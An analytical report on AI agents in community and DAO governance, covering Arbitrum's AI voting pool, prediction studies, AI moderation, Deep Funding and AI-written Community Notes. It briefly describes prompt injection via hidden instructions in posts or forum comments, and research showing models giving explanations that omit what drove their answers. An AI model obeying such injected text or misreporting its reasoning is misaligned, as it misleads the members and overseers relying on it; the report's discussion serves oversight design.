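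In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on the research forum ethresear.ch, BeTrueCore accepts the diagnosis but argues that people should still vote themselves, because voting expresses a member's values directly and an agent can only interpret them. BeTrueCore wants people to cast encrypted votes, with running totals hidden until a fixed hour, and would let AI read the records but not vote.

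The objection has some force, because people often work out what they think of a proposal while reading it, and an agent trained on their past statements may have no basis for predicting their view. BeTrueCore's own plan, for a platform nobody has built yet, is less convincing. Participants would make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours by its own estimate, so it would suit people with more free time than most members have. It would also give more weight to members with a record of good ethical judgments, which would give a great deal of power to whoever defines "good".

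### Event Horizon on Arbitrum

AI agents began voting on Arbitrum about eleven months before Buterin's proposal, using votes that the DAO had lent to a pool of human voters. In August 2024, a team called Event Horizon asked the DAO to lend 7 million ARB from its treasury to a voting pool for small holders. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) argued that someone with $500 worth of ARB had no rational reason to vote because such a small holding would change nothing. Anyone could vote in the pool after getting a free pass and completing a check meant to stop people from using several accounts.

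Whichever option won inside the pool received all 7 million votes. If 15 people took part, any eight of them could direct all the votes. Event Horizon saw this as an incentive to vote, because each voter had more influence when fewer people voted.

The DAO approved the loan for one year, with several safeguards. Event Horizon could vote with the tokens but not spend them. Three members of a five-person committee could turn any of the pool's votes into an abstention, and the DAO could recall the tokens through a vote off the blockchain. A group of key holders called the MSS soon replaced the committee, according to the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024).

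Turnout was low, at about 15 voters per proposal in October and 18 in December, according to Event Horizon's updates (2024). In the December update, the team also said that it was exploring AI agents that would vote according to their owners' priorities, and that it wanted to work out the details with the community.

Event Horizon introduced the agents about halfway through the year. In its half-year report, it admitted that it had forecast a few thousand voters per proposal but attracted only 10 to 15 for most of that period. Two weeks after the switch to agents, it had about 150 of them.

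Owners could set up an agent by answering a few questions in under two minutes, then refine it by chatting with it. The agent took account of the proposal and the forum discussion, and voted "without human input", according to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*. Owners could preview the vote, read the agent's reasons and override the agent by voting themselves. But the pool still voted as a block, so an owner who overrode her agent changed only one of about 150 votes in the pool, which usually didn't change how the block voted.

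Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 people with 95% accuracy would be clearly better than ten people voting for themselves. On this view, people lose nothing when software casts their votes, as long as the votes express what they want. The argument depends on the 95% figure, which was hypothetical.

### The dispute over the mandate

In May 2025 the research group L2BEAT asked the DAO to decide whether it accepted the change. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* called the move to agents a good approach, but one that members had never approved. It offered three options:

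- A: accept the change and leave the pool with 7 million ARB.
- B: accept the change and cut the pool to 100,000 ARB.
- C: end the experiment and return everything to the treasury.

None of the options restored the pool members originally approved, in which people did the voting. Some delegates also wanted a figure between 100,000 and 7 million.

Event Horizon had already argued that its mission had always been to increase the number of voters, and that the agents were only a new means. Most of the delegates who commented disagreed. One of them, Curia, wanted to cut the loan to zero until Event Horizon won approval for a new mandate. Another delegate, SEEDGov, noted that the pool now had 187 active agents, although only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. The question was reasonable because Event Horizon had recently discovered that the check against multiple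 accounts was too weak.

Other delegates worried about the quorum. Arbitrum was about to lower it from 5% to 4.5% because proposals were struggling to reach it, and one delegate estimated that withdrawing the 7 million ARB would cancel a quarter of the benefit. For this reason, that delegate initially favoured option A, although they disliked the agents. A community that depends on an agent's votes to reach its quorum may find it hard to withdraw those votes, even if the agent performs badly.

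Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal, and its pool cast 189 votes for option B, 25 for A and three for C, with one abstention. The published count does not separate people's votes from agents' votes, so agents may have cast most of the votes to reduce their own power. Option B also received the most votes across the DAO, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the remaining loan lapsed around September 2025 when the DAO did not renew it.

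The switch was a key decision for the DAO, although Event Horizon had treated it as a product decision. The pool was Arbitrum's 19th-largest delegate, so the switch affected every member. It also changed who or what could take part in making the rules, which in Ostrom's terms is a constitutional choice.

The wording of the 2024 proposal also supports the critics' case. It promised to bring "thousands more minds" into governance and described the pool as expressing the collective thinking of hundreds of pass holders. Members who lent the votes for that reason would not have got what they wanted from agents whose owners never read a proposal, even if the vote count had reached the target.

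The MSS could block individual votes and the DAO could recall the tokens, but no safeguard required Event Horizon to ask for approval before it replaced human voters with software. Agents had been voting for weeks before L2BEAT asked members about the change. If the loan had ended automatically once people stopped casting the votes, Event Horizon would have had to seek approval first.

### Does matching past votes make an agent representative?

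In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, Lido and Uniswap. For each proposal, the agent collected the text and the voting record, rated the tone of the forum comments, and looked up how the token's price had moved after similar proposals. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then chose an option and wrote a justification, but no real votes depended on its choices.

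The agent chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases. People who had voted at least five times had backed the winner 76.6% of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues also found that the agent's choice had received an average of 91% of the vote, whether they counted voters or voting power.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. An agent that approved almost everything might have done nearly as well. The agent could see the running count, but this made little difference. It still chose the winner 91.7% of the time without the count or the forum discussion.

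The agent's success rate fell to 54.2% on the 156 proposals where the winner received no more than 60% of the voting power. That is only slightly better than chance on a two-option vote, though about a quarter of these proposals offered more than two options. In these close votes, the agent agreed with 67% of the voters, but they held only 45% of the voting power, so it tended to side with small holders.

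Even a perfect score would not show that the agent represented anyone. Suppose a DAO approves 90% of grant proposals, and one member opposes them all because she wants to save the treasury for emergencies. An agent that represented her perfectly would back the winning side only 10% of the time and score 10%, while one that ignored her and voted for every grant would score 90%.

The agent's instructions weren't tailored to individual members either. It was told to choose whatever would maximize the organization's long-term growth, so it would have cast the same vote for a speculator as for someone who cared mainly about decentralization. Capponi and colleagues suggest it could stand in for an average voter. But if every absent member used it, the count would not reflect the differences between them.

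QOC DAO, a design by Marc Jansen and Christophe Verdot (2025), goes further because it would hand decisions over to AI in stages. It breaks each decision into a question, the options and weighted criteria for judging them. People score the options at first, then they score them with help from AI, and in the last stage AI agents score them alone. Members could keep some control at that stage by choosing the criteria and weights, a form of anticipatory oversight. If agents chose those too, members could influence a decision only by stopping it.

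Such designs are still mostly plans. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of 133 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, found few whose agents take part in governance.

### How well can a model predict one person's vote?

A personal agent has to predict what its owner would decide, which is a different task from predicting the result of the vote. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model correctly predicted about 69% of each person's answers to a long social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 81% of the time.

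People's inconsistency therefore limits how accurate an agent can be, and agents may not reach Event Horizon's hypothetical 95% on many questions. Event Horizon's agents also started from a few answers given in two minutes, and a DAO proposal may concern a technical matter the owner has never expressed a view on. But newer models may predict better, and an agent can learn from its owner's corrections.

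Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) came closer to real political choices in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They trained models on Brazilians' preferences among policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's other choices better than a rule that assumed people always sided with their preferred candidate. The models had therefore learned more about people than which candidate they preferred, but choosing between policies in a study is easier than judging a proposal that could drain a treasury.

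### A thousand copies of one voter

Large groups can make good decisions even if their members are often wrong, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose a proposal has a right answer and 1,001 people vote on it independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(1001 − k), summed from k = 501 to k = 1001.

The expected number of correct votes is about 601, with a standard deviation of 15.5. A majority is 501 votes, so the group will be wrong in fewer than one in ten billion decisions. This result illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem.

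Now replace the people with 1,001 copies of one model that is right about 60% of proposals. If the copies all give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, and the other 1,000 votes add nothing. Using several models helps less than one might expect:

| Who votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One voter | 60% |
| 1,001 copies of one model | 60% |
| 1,001 agents divided evenly among three independent models | 65% |
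| 1,001 agents divided evenly among five independent models | 68% |
| 1,001 independent voters | Almost 100% |

Random variation in a model's output doesn't solve the problem. If each copy has a 40% chance of answering a particular question correctly, a majority of 1,001 copies will almost certainly be wrong.

Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Five models may therefore be worth fewer than five independent voters.

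Shared errors also matter in the many votes that have no right answer because they concern what members want. Suppose 550 members oppose a proposal and 450 support it, and their agents vote as the members would have 90% of the time. If both groups' agents make mistakes at the same rate, about 540 agents will vote against and the proposal will still fail. But if all 100 mistakes turn opposition into support, the proposal will pass by 550 to 450, even though the agents are just as accurate.

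Personal instructions should make the agents' votes more varied, but the agents may still react in the same way to the same text. In a test that Event Horizon ran on the proposal to lower Arbitrum's quorum, about 93% of its agents were in favour. Their owners may have agreed with the proposal, or its arguments may have swayed the model's output. Only a comparison with the owners' own votes could show which explanation is right. Attackers could also manipulate agents that read forum threads, since one comment with hidden instructions could influence hundreds of votes.

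### Keeping the member in charge

An agent should not rely only on its own confidence to decide when to consult its owner. In studies of fact-checking and other tasks, Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by sending people the cases where the AI was least sure, but Xu and colleagues found a model that was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A DAO can use more visible signals, such as how close a vote is. The DAO-AI agent did badly on close votes, which made up fewer than 5% of the proposals in that study. A member of a DAO with 100 proposals a year might therefore have to decide roughly five close votes herself, as well as any key decisions. The agent would have to ask her while voting was still open, when it could only estimate how close the result would be.

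If the owner doesn't answer, the agent should probably abstain on such votes. This lowers turnout somewhat, but otherwise the owner's silence would count as approval of whatever the agent chose. When the agent asks, it should show the proposal and the main arguments before its own recommendation, so the owner can form a view first.

An override window lets the owner see the planned vote and change it before voting ends, whereas a timelock starts only afterwards. Event Horizon provided previews and overrides, and expected owners to need them less as the agents improved. But people who use an agent because they have no time to read proposals are unlikely to check its votes carefully, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they would miss many mistakes even if they did. The window is most useful to a member who already cares about a particular proposal. In a pool like Event Horizon's,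 it would protect her better if the pool divided its votes in proportion to its members' choices, which Event Horizon listed as a possible future feature.

The Arbitrum case is the best practical evidence that revocation can work. The DAO took back almost all the votes within a few weeks, partly because Event Horizon had never held the tokens and the recall did not require a vote on the blockchain. The rest expired at the one-year limit, without anyone having to campaign for it. A personal agent's authority should likewise expire after a fixed period unless its owner renews it, since a member who has forgotten about her agent won't think to revoke it.

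Caps limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices. L2BEAT chose 100,000 ARB because it would let the pool's users take part meaningfully but was unlikely to decide a vote or attract attackers. That is about 460 ARB for each of the 218 votes in the pool's June ballot, compared with 32,000 before. Event Horizon had suggested instead that its pool abstain from any contentious vote it was likely to decide. Both limits prevent agents from taking over a decision, but they also largely defeat the original purpose of giving small holders a say.

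A cap on each agent or pool also doesn't address shared errors, because 1,000 small agents can run on one model. Several delegates wanted Arbitrum to divide votes among competing providers, as another DAO, Optimism, was trying to do. This would help only if the providers used different models, so a DAO would need to know which model each agent ran on and limit the total votes cast through any one model. No experiment has shown what that limit should be, and members could evade it by running agents privately.

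Publishing agents' reasons makes such problems easier to spot. If 190 agents with supposedly different owners give the same reason in almost the same words, other members can ask whether the owners really share it. At first, Event Horizon showed an agent's reasons only to its owner, which helped the owner correct the agent but did not let other members compare reasons across agents.

The reasons an agent gives may not explain its vote, however. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A more reliable check would be to ask a random sample of owners how they would vote before showing them how their agents had voted. The DAO could then publish how often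 owners and agents agreed, and whether the agents' mistakes tended to favour one side.

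## Can a community set the rules and check samples while AI does the rest?

Asking a random sample of owners to check their agents' votes takes little human effort, and several designs for moderation, grants and fact-checking also keep human effort low. People write the rules or judge a limited number of cases, and AI does the rest. This can save a lot of time, but it keeps people in control only if their decisions determine the automatic ones.

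### Rules that a model reads

Reddit's Rules Hub uses an approach called policy-as-prompt, in which a language model receives a community's written rules as instructions, along with each post it has to judge. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the approach is appealing because a community can change what the system enforces by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model. If the subreddit had added "but members may link to their own free guides" to its ban on self-promotion, the potter's posts would probably have stayed up.

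Neumann and colleagues object that written instructions do not reliably bind a model. The model processes the rules and the post as parts of the same text, so a shop could hide a sentence in its advertisement stating that the moderators have already approved it. This trick, called prompt injection, often fails, but AutoModerator is immune to it because it does not interpret text. The paper relies on earlier research and does not test a moderation system, so it can't show how often instructions fail in practice. A forum could find out by running old posts through the model with the same rule worded in several ways, which is one of the checks the paper recommends.

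Another objection is that a community's rules rank near the bottom of the instructions a model follows. Models are supposed to put their developer's instructions first, then those of the company that built the product, and then those of its users. This hardly matters for a ban on advertising, but it could matter a great deal in a forum where drug users tell each other how to avoid an overdose, or where survivors of abuse quote the threats they received. Even if the moderators write that such posts are welcome, the model may flag them because of an instruction the moderators cannot see. The moderators might then spend weeks rewording a rule that isn't causing the problem. Running a downloadable model on the forum's own computer removes the intermediate company's instructions, but not the behavior that the developer trained into the model.

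Moderators who stop judging cases also stop noticing patterns that show how a rule should change, such as teachers being caught by the self-promotion filter. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their rules so that a model can apply them more consistently. "Be patient with beginners" might become "Do not insult accounts with fewer than ten posts", which loses most of the original meaning. More capable models would follow instructions better, but they could also give moderators even less reason to read the cases, so that they miss more of the patterns.

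Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation. If a busy forum finds this too much work, it could still keep some of the knowledge by having moderators judge a share of the cases before they see the model's verdict.

### A constitution that members can amend

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider (2026) wants to give members more power by giving AI more power than policy-as-prompt does. He calls the usual arrangement online "implicit feudalism": whoever founded the group or runs the server holds all the permissions, and members cannot remove that person. For years he favored fixed software as the remedy. Groups would install ready-made modules, such as a referendum on removing an administrator, and the code would carry out the result. PolicyKit follows a similar idea. Schneider built a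 tool of this kind and found it hard to do well, and the approach never spread far. He adds that DAOs using modular software have often suffered from hacks and from people who followed the rules as written while defeating their purpose.

A constitutional agent would hold the administrator's permissions and follow a document every member can read. The founders could start from a template. The document might contain exact procedures, including the number of votes needed to amend it, and a description of the group's values. The agent would work out how to apply it using the platform's existing controls. If the bicycle forum's constitution allowed a majority to dismiss a moderator, the agent would withdraw the moderator's permissions after the vote, without waiting for an administrator. Schneider helps to run Social.coop, a democratic social media server, and reports that its technical volunteers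 sometimes carry out members' decisions very slowly or not at all.

The objections to policy-as-prompt apply more strongly here, because the constitution is itself a prompt, and someone could lose their permissions as well as their post if the model misreads it. Schneider hopes that a well-written constitution can compensate for a model's biases, but he has not tested this. He calls his conclusion reluctant. Research by Metagov, a group he works with, suggests that AI in governance may simply replace the work of running a community with the work of managing its bots.

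Schneider mentions two possible checks. A supermajority of members could override the agent, and a platform could impose a "meta-constitution" that limits what each group's constitution may say. The override is dependable only if it works without the agent's cooperation. An agent that counts the votes to override it could miscount them or fail to act on them, so a small fixed program should count the votes and be able to suspend the agent's permissions. The meta-constitution could protect minorities, but it would also let the platform's owner overrule the members.

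Whether such an agent is an improvement depends on what it replaces. In a group whose founder can expel anyone for any reason, a somewhat unreliable agent with public rules and an off switch may be a clear improvement. A DAO whose contracts already count votes and release payments exactly as written would take a needless risk by replacing them with such an agent.

### Competing models and a human jury

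A readable constitution doesn't tell members how well the model applies it. In an essay of February 2025, Buterin proposed a way to control AI by its results, which he summed up as using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. People would supply a small number of carefully considered judgments, and AI would make the many decisions that should follow from them. Buterin did not want a single official model, because whoever controlled it would control the decisions. He wanted an open competition, in a form he called distilled human judgment:

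1. The organizers set a question with many parts, such as how much each of several thousand software projects deserves.
2. Anyone can enter a model that answers every part.
3. A human jury answers a small sample of the parts.
4. A formula finds the models that agree best with the jury, and their answers settle all the parts, including those that no juror looked at.

The jurors don't need to understand the models. If the jurors' judgments changed, a different model should win, which is close to what the tracking condition requires.

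Deep Funding, a programme that supports software that Ethereum depends on, has tried this with real money. In a trial in late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons between pairs of projects, stating which was more valuable and by how much. Contestants submitted 30 entries, and the organizers used the winning model's predictions to divide the funds, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. A follow-up round with $350,000 lets traders bet on what the jury would decide and uses the resulting market prices to divide the money.

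Models can predict such allocations fairly well. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a related contest in which 11 models predicted how $1.5 million in grants would be divided among projects. The best had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that the winning models relied heavily on the number of contributors to a project and the amounts they had given before. Such models may predict well but undervalue good new projects.

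The jury has caused more difficulty than the models. The blogger kronosapiens (2025), who helped design the jurors' task, analysed 611 of their judgments. Two jurors who compared the same pair chose the same project 89% of the time when the projects were diverse, but only 63% of the time when they were similar. Suppose every juror picks the more widely favoured project with probability *p*. Two jurors then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 63% agreement implies that *p* is about 75%. Even a model that always picked the favourite would differ from about one in four of the jurors' choices on similar pairs. The 63% comes from just 60 pairs, so these figures are rough.

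Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that they typically rated one project five times as valuable as another, while the values that best fitted all their comparisons implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool for writing programs in it. Because a few hundred judgments determined all the funding, one careless rating could shift a lot of money. Combined with the other judgments, this one gave Solidity roughly a quarter of the funding, and nothing on the screen warned the juror that it would.

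Niemerg built a better interface, called Verdict, and opened it to the public, but only about 20 people completed the process in three months. He concluded that the main obstacle was motivation. He recommends that every project seeking money supply at least one juror. These jurors would know the software, but they would also be competing for the same funds.

To make the task easier, Verdict shows jurors an AI-generated summary of each project and a recommended verdict, also generated by AI. On a later screen, software maintainers see a list of the components their project uses, with AI-generated weights already filled in, and correct those they disagree with. Jurors liked the summaries, and maintainers changed some of the weights. But Anas, a contestant, treated the pre-filled weights in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* as the best guide to the jury's answers, because most jurors would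 probably edit only a few. A model that wins this way has learned to predict another model's suggestions that people approved. Verdict could avoid this by showing its suggestions only after a juror has answered.

Someone also has to decide which judgments count. In the $350,000 round, a three-person committee accepts judgments backed by strong reasons and rejects the rest, and any two members can appoint new ones. The organizers call this a stopgap and acknowledge that the committee has significant power. Buterin has praised Deep Funding for preserving human agency. But Live Bitcoin News reports that he also thinks it assumes broad agreement to put money into one mechanism, which he considers unrealistic at present.

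### How many cases should people check?

Suppose that the bicycle forum's model makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 1% are bad, and moderators check 300 at random. The chance that a given check finds a good decision is 0.99, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At three minutes each, the checks take 15 hours a month. That is a modest price for a 95% chance of discovering that something is wrong. Rarer errors are much harder to find:

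| Share of decisions that are bad | Chance that 300 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost zero | About 60 |
| 1% | 5% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | About 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that moderators recognize every bad decision they see. If they recognize only 70% of them, the chance of finding none at a 1% error rate rises from 5% to 12%. Moderators who do find an error still know little about how many there are. If they find three in the 300 checks, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

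The rarest errors are often the most serious. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 decisions are permanent bans and five of those are wrongful. A random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including at least one of the five. If the moderators instead read all 60 bans and choose their other 240 checks at random, they will see every wrongful ban, and their chance of missing all the ordinary errors rises only from 5% to 9%.

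Targeted checks can also focus on cases with warning signs. In one version of *Deep Funding*, judges examine the projects whose market prices swing most or show signs of manipulation. A forum might check cases where two models disagree or a member complained. Because these cases are not typical, a community also needs some random checks to estimate the overall error rate.

A sample large enough to expose a bad model may still be too small to choose between good ones. If one model is right 96% of the time and another 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the worse one will do better on 300 cases about a quarter of the time. With 30 contestants, luck matters even more. Contestants also have a reason to tailor their models to the test rather than the task. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, describes relying on the competition's own data and scoring formula rather than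 guessing what jurors were thinking. This is a sensible way to avoid being misled by irrelevant data, but it doesn't ensure that the model would follow the jurors' values on new kinds of projects. Deep Funding kept some judgments secret until the final ranking, which at least stops contestants from memorizing the answers.

### AI drafts and people rate

Sampling lets most decisions take effect without any human judgment. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, requires human judgment before any note is published. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

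Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the scoring method under the project's original name. The software predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is this rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, and their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that leniency and shared views can't explain, and it is the note's score. The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without labels for who is on the left or right. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40.

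Two hypothetical notes have ten ratings each, eight from people with a viewpoint of −1 and two from people with a viewpoint of +1. In this example, μ is 0.3 and all the raters are equally lenient, so i_u is zero.

| | Average rating from the eight | Average rating from the two | Overall average | Slant (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

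For note A, only a slant of −0.5 and a score of 0.2 fit both groups, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Note A is more popular, but only note B passes. The real calculation is stricter because it also shrinks every value towards zero, and shrinks scores more strongly than slants. A note with few ratings therefore needs very broad support to pass.

The method has drawbacks. The 2022 version excluded raters whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than about two-thirds of the time. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote notes, this removed roughly half of all raters. It kept out careless and malicious people, but also honest people who were often in the minority. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes.

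Since September 2025, anyone who meets X's conditions can run an AI that writes notes. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, such as whether their links work. After that, its daily limit depends on how people rate its notes. If its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent total, it can submit 50 a day, and at 20% it can submit 500. If raters reject at least eight of its last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit falls to two.

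AI's share of Community Notes has grown very quickly. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, which together wrote 7.4% of all notes. By June 2026, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) found a similarly high share in its own analysis.

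Raters seem to like the AI notes. In R Street's data, 18.0% of AI notes became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. A smaller share of the AI notes became public, 13% compared with 18%, probably in part because they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on the same post, the AI notes scored slightly better than the human notes.

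These results measure approval, not accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes that seemed not to account for Donald Trump's return to the presidency, including one that called him a private citizen. Raters kept all of these notes from appearing, which is encouraging, but the mistakes were easy to spot. The experiments on automation bias suggest that raters would catch fewer errors that sound plausible.

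Human attention now limits the system. R Street counted 1.4 million enrolled participants and 35.5 million ratings, but some participants may rate rarely or never. A note generally needs about ten ratings before X can show it, and 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. The Community Notes team designed its AI writer to use human ratings sparingly. One model predicts which posts are worth a note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. As a result, the writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the public notes.

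The savings move some decisions from people to software. Raters decide whether a note appears, but they never see the drafts that a model rejected, and a model can withdraw a note after three early ratings, even if later raters might have approved it. The AI writer also learns from past ratings, so it gets better at writing notes that raters approve, whether or not the raters are right. Human authors are an important safeguard against this because they can write about any post. In June, 30% of the posts with a public note had no AI note, not even a deleted one.

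That safeguard depends on people continuing to write. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found substantial turnover among authors, and Indicator suggests that AI writers may make people less motivated to contribute. R Street saw no sign of this up to March 2026, when the number of human notes was still fairly stable, but AI was writing far more notes by June. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, X is also testing a feature that lets volunteers request an AI draft. This will make it harder to tell which notes are human.

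### Who can change the rules, the model and the sample?

All these designs leave people some important decisions, but often not the same people.

| Design | Who can change the rules? | Who can change the model? | Who chooses the cases that people judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-as-prompt on a company's platform | Moderators, below the instructions of the company and the model's developer | The company | Moderators, from the queue, logs and complaints |
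| Constitutional agent (a proposal) | Members, by the amendment procedure and within any meta-constitution | Whoever runs the agent, unless the constitution says otherwise | Nobody, unless the constitution provides for checks |
| Distilled human judgment, as in Deep Funding | The organizers | Anyone can enter one, and the jury's judgments or the market decide its influence | The organizers and their software, with some choice by jurors, and a committee decides which judgments count |
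| Community Notes | X | Each AI writer's operator, within X's conditions | Raters, from the notes that AI and human authors submit and do not delete |

In principle, the constitutional agent gives members the most control over the rules, but whoever runs the agent could change how it interprets the constitution by replacing the model, as Reddit can with Rules Hub. Members could require notice before the model is replaced, and a vote if the new model's decisions on old cases are very different.

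Deep Funding is more open about its models than about the human judgments that are supposed to control them. Its operators manually added their own project to the list of those eligible for money. They disclosed this and may well deserve a share, but the contestants and jurors had no vote on it. In Community Notes, by contrast, a very large group decides whether each note is shown, but X alone sets the scoring formula, the quotas and the tests for AI writers. X publishes the code and data, so outsiders can notice a change in the formula but cannot block it.

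Communities are most likely to overlook who chooses the sample. A company that selects which decisions moderators see can make a poor model look good without changing any of the model's decisions. Moderators with access to the full log can avoid this by choosing the sample at random. They could then ask members who did not help write the rules to judge those cases before seeing how the model decided them.

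## Who answers for an automated decision that goes wrong?

When a review finds that a ban was wrong, the banned member will want someone to explain the mistake, correct it and bear the consequences. A moderator who made the decision herself can usually do all three. When the decision is automated, many people contribute to it, and those who can explain it often can't reverse it.

Suppose the bicycle forum's members have voted to ban coordinated advertising. One volunteer turns the vote into a written rule, and a moderator gives the rule to an AI tool that she rents from a small company. The tool can ban accounts by itself, and its notices carry her name. One Friday the company updates the model. That night 38 members of a Polish touring club join the forum and post links to the same brake recall notice. The tool classifies them as an advertising network and bans them all while the moderator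 is asleep.

Only the company has much chance of explaining why the model misclassified a recall notice as advertising, but the moderator is the only one who can lift the bans. The club's members are also angry at her, because hers is the only name they have seen.

### Four gaps in responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Nobody can fully predict or control what these machines do, so it seems unfair to blame anyone for it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides this problem into four gaps.

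A culpability gap opens when people could together have prevented something from going wrong, but each has a legitimate excuse. The moderator didn't know about the update, the company's engineers had never heard of the brake recall, and the volunteer who wrote the rule was thinking of shops. Large organizations produced such gaps long before AI, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds software that even its makers find hard to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves will take less care, and that victims will go without compensation or look for a scapegoat.

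A moral accountability gap means people can no longer explain their own actions to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from an opaque system. Similarly, the moderator can tell the club that its members' scores were high, but can't explain why they were high.

The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe the public an explanation and may face consequences if it is a poor one. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom citizens can't question. Something similar has happened at a bicycle forum, though it isn't a public authority. Its members voted on coordinated advertising, but a company they have no say over decided in practice what counts as coordinated.

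An active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when people don't realize that preventing harm is their job, or realize it but lack the means or motivation to do it. An engineer at the company may believe that her job ends with a good score on the test data. The moderator may know that she should test the tool after every update but have no way to find out when one has happened.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the tool had printed "identical links from new accounts" on each notice, the moderator could have explained the bans, but checking the update would still have been nobody's job. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize proposals that rely only on explainable AI or only on new liability laws.

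### Why the nearest person gets the blame

People still blame someone when there is a gap in responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator of a complex automated system absorbs the moral and legal impact of a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

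Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

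Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that attention didn't extend beyond them to the people who had designed the control room or run the plant. She chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

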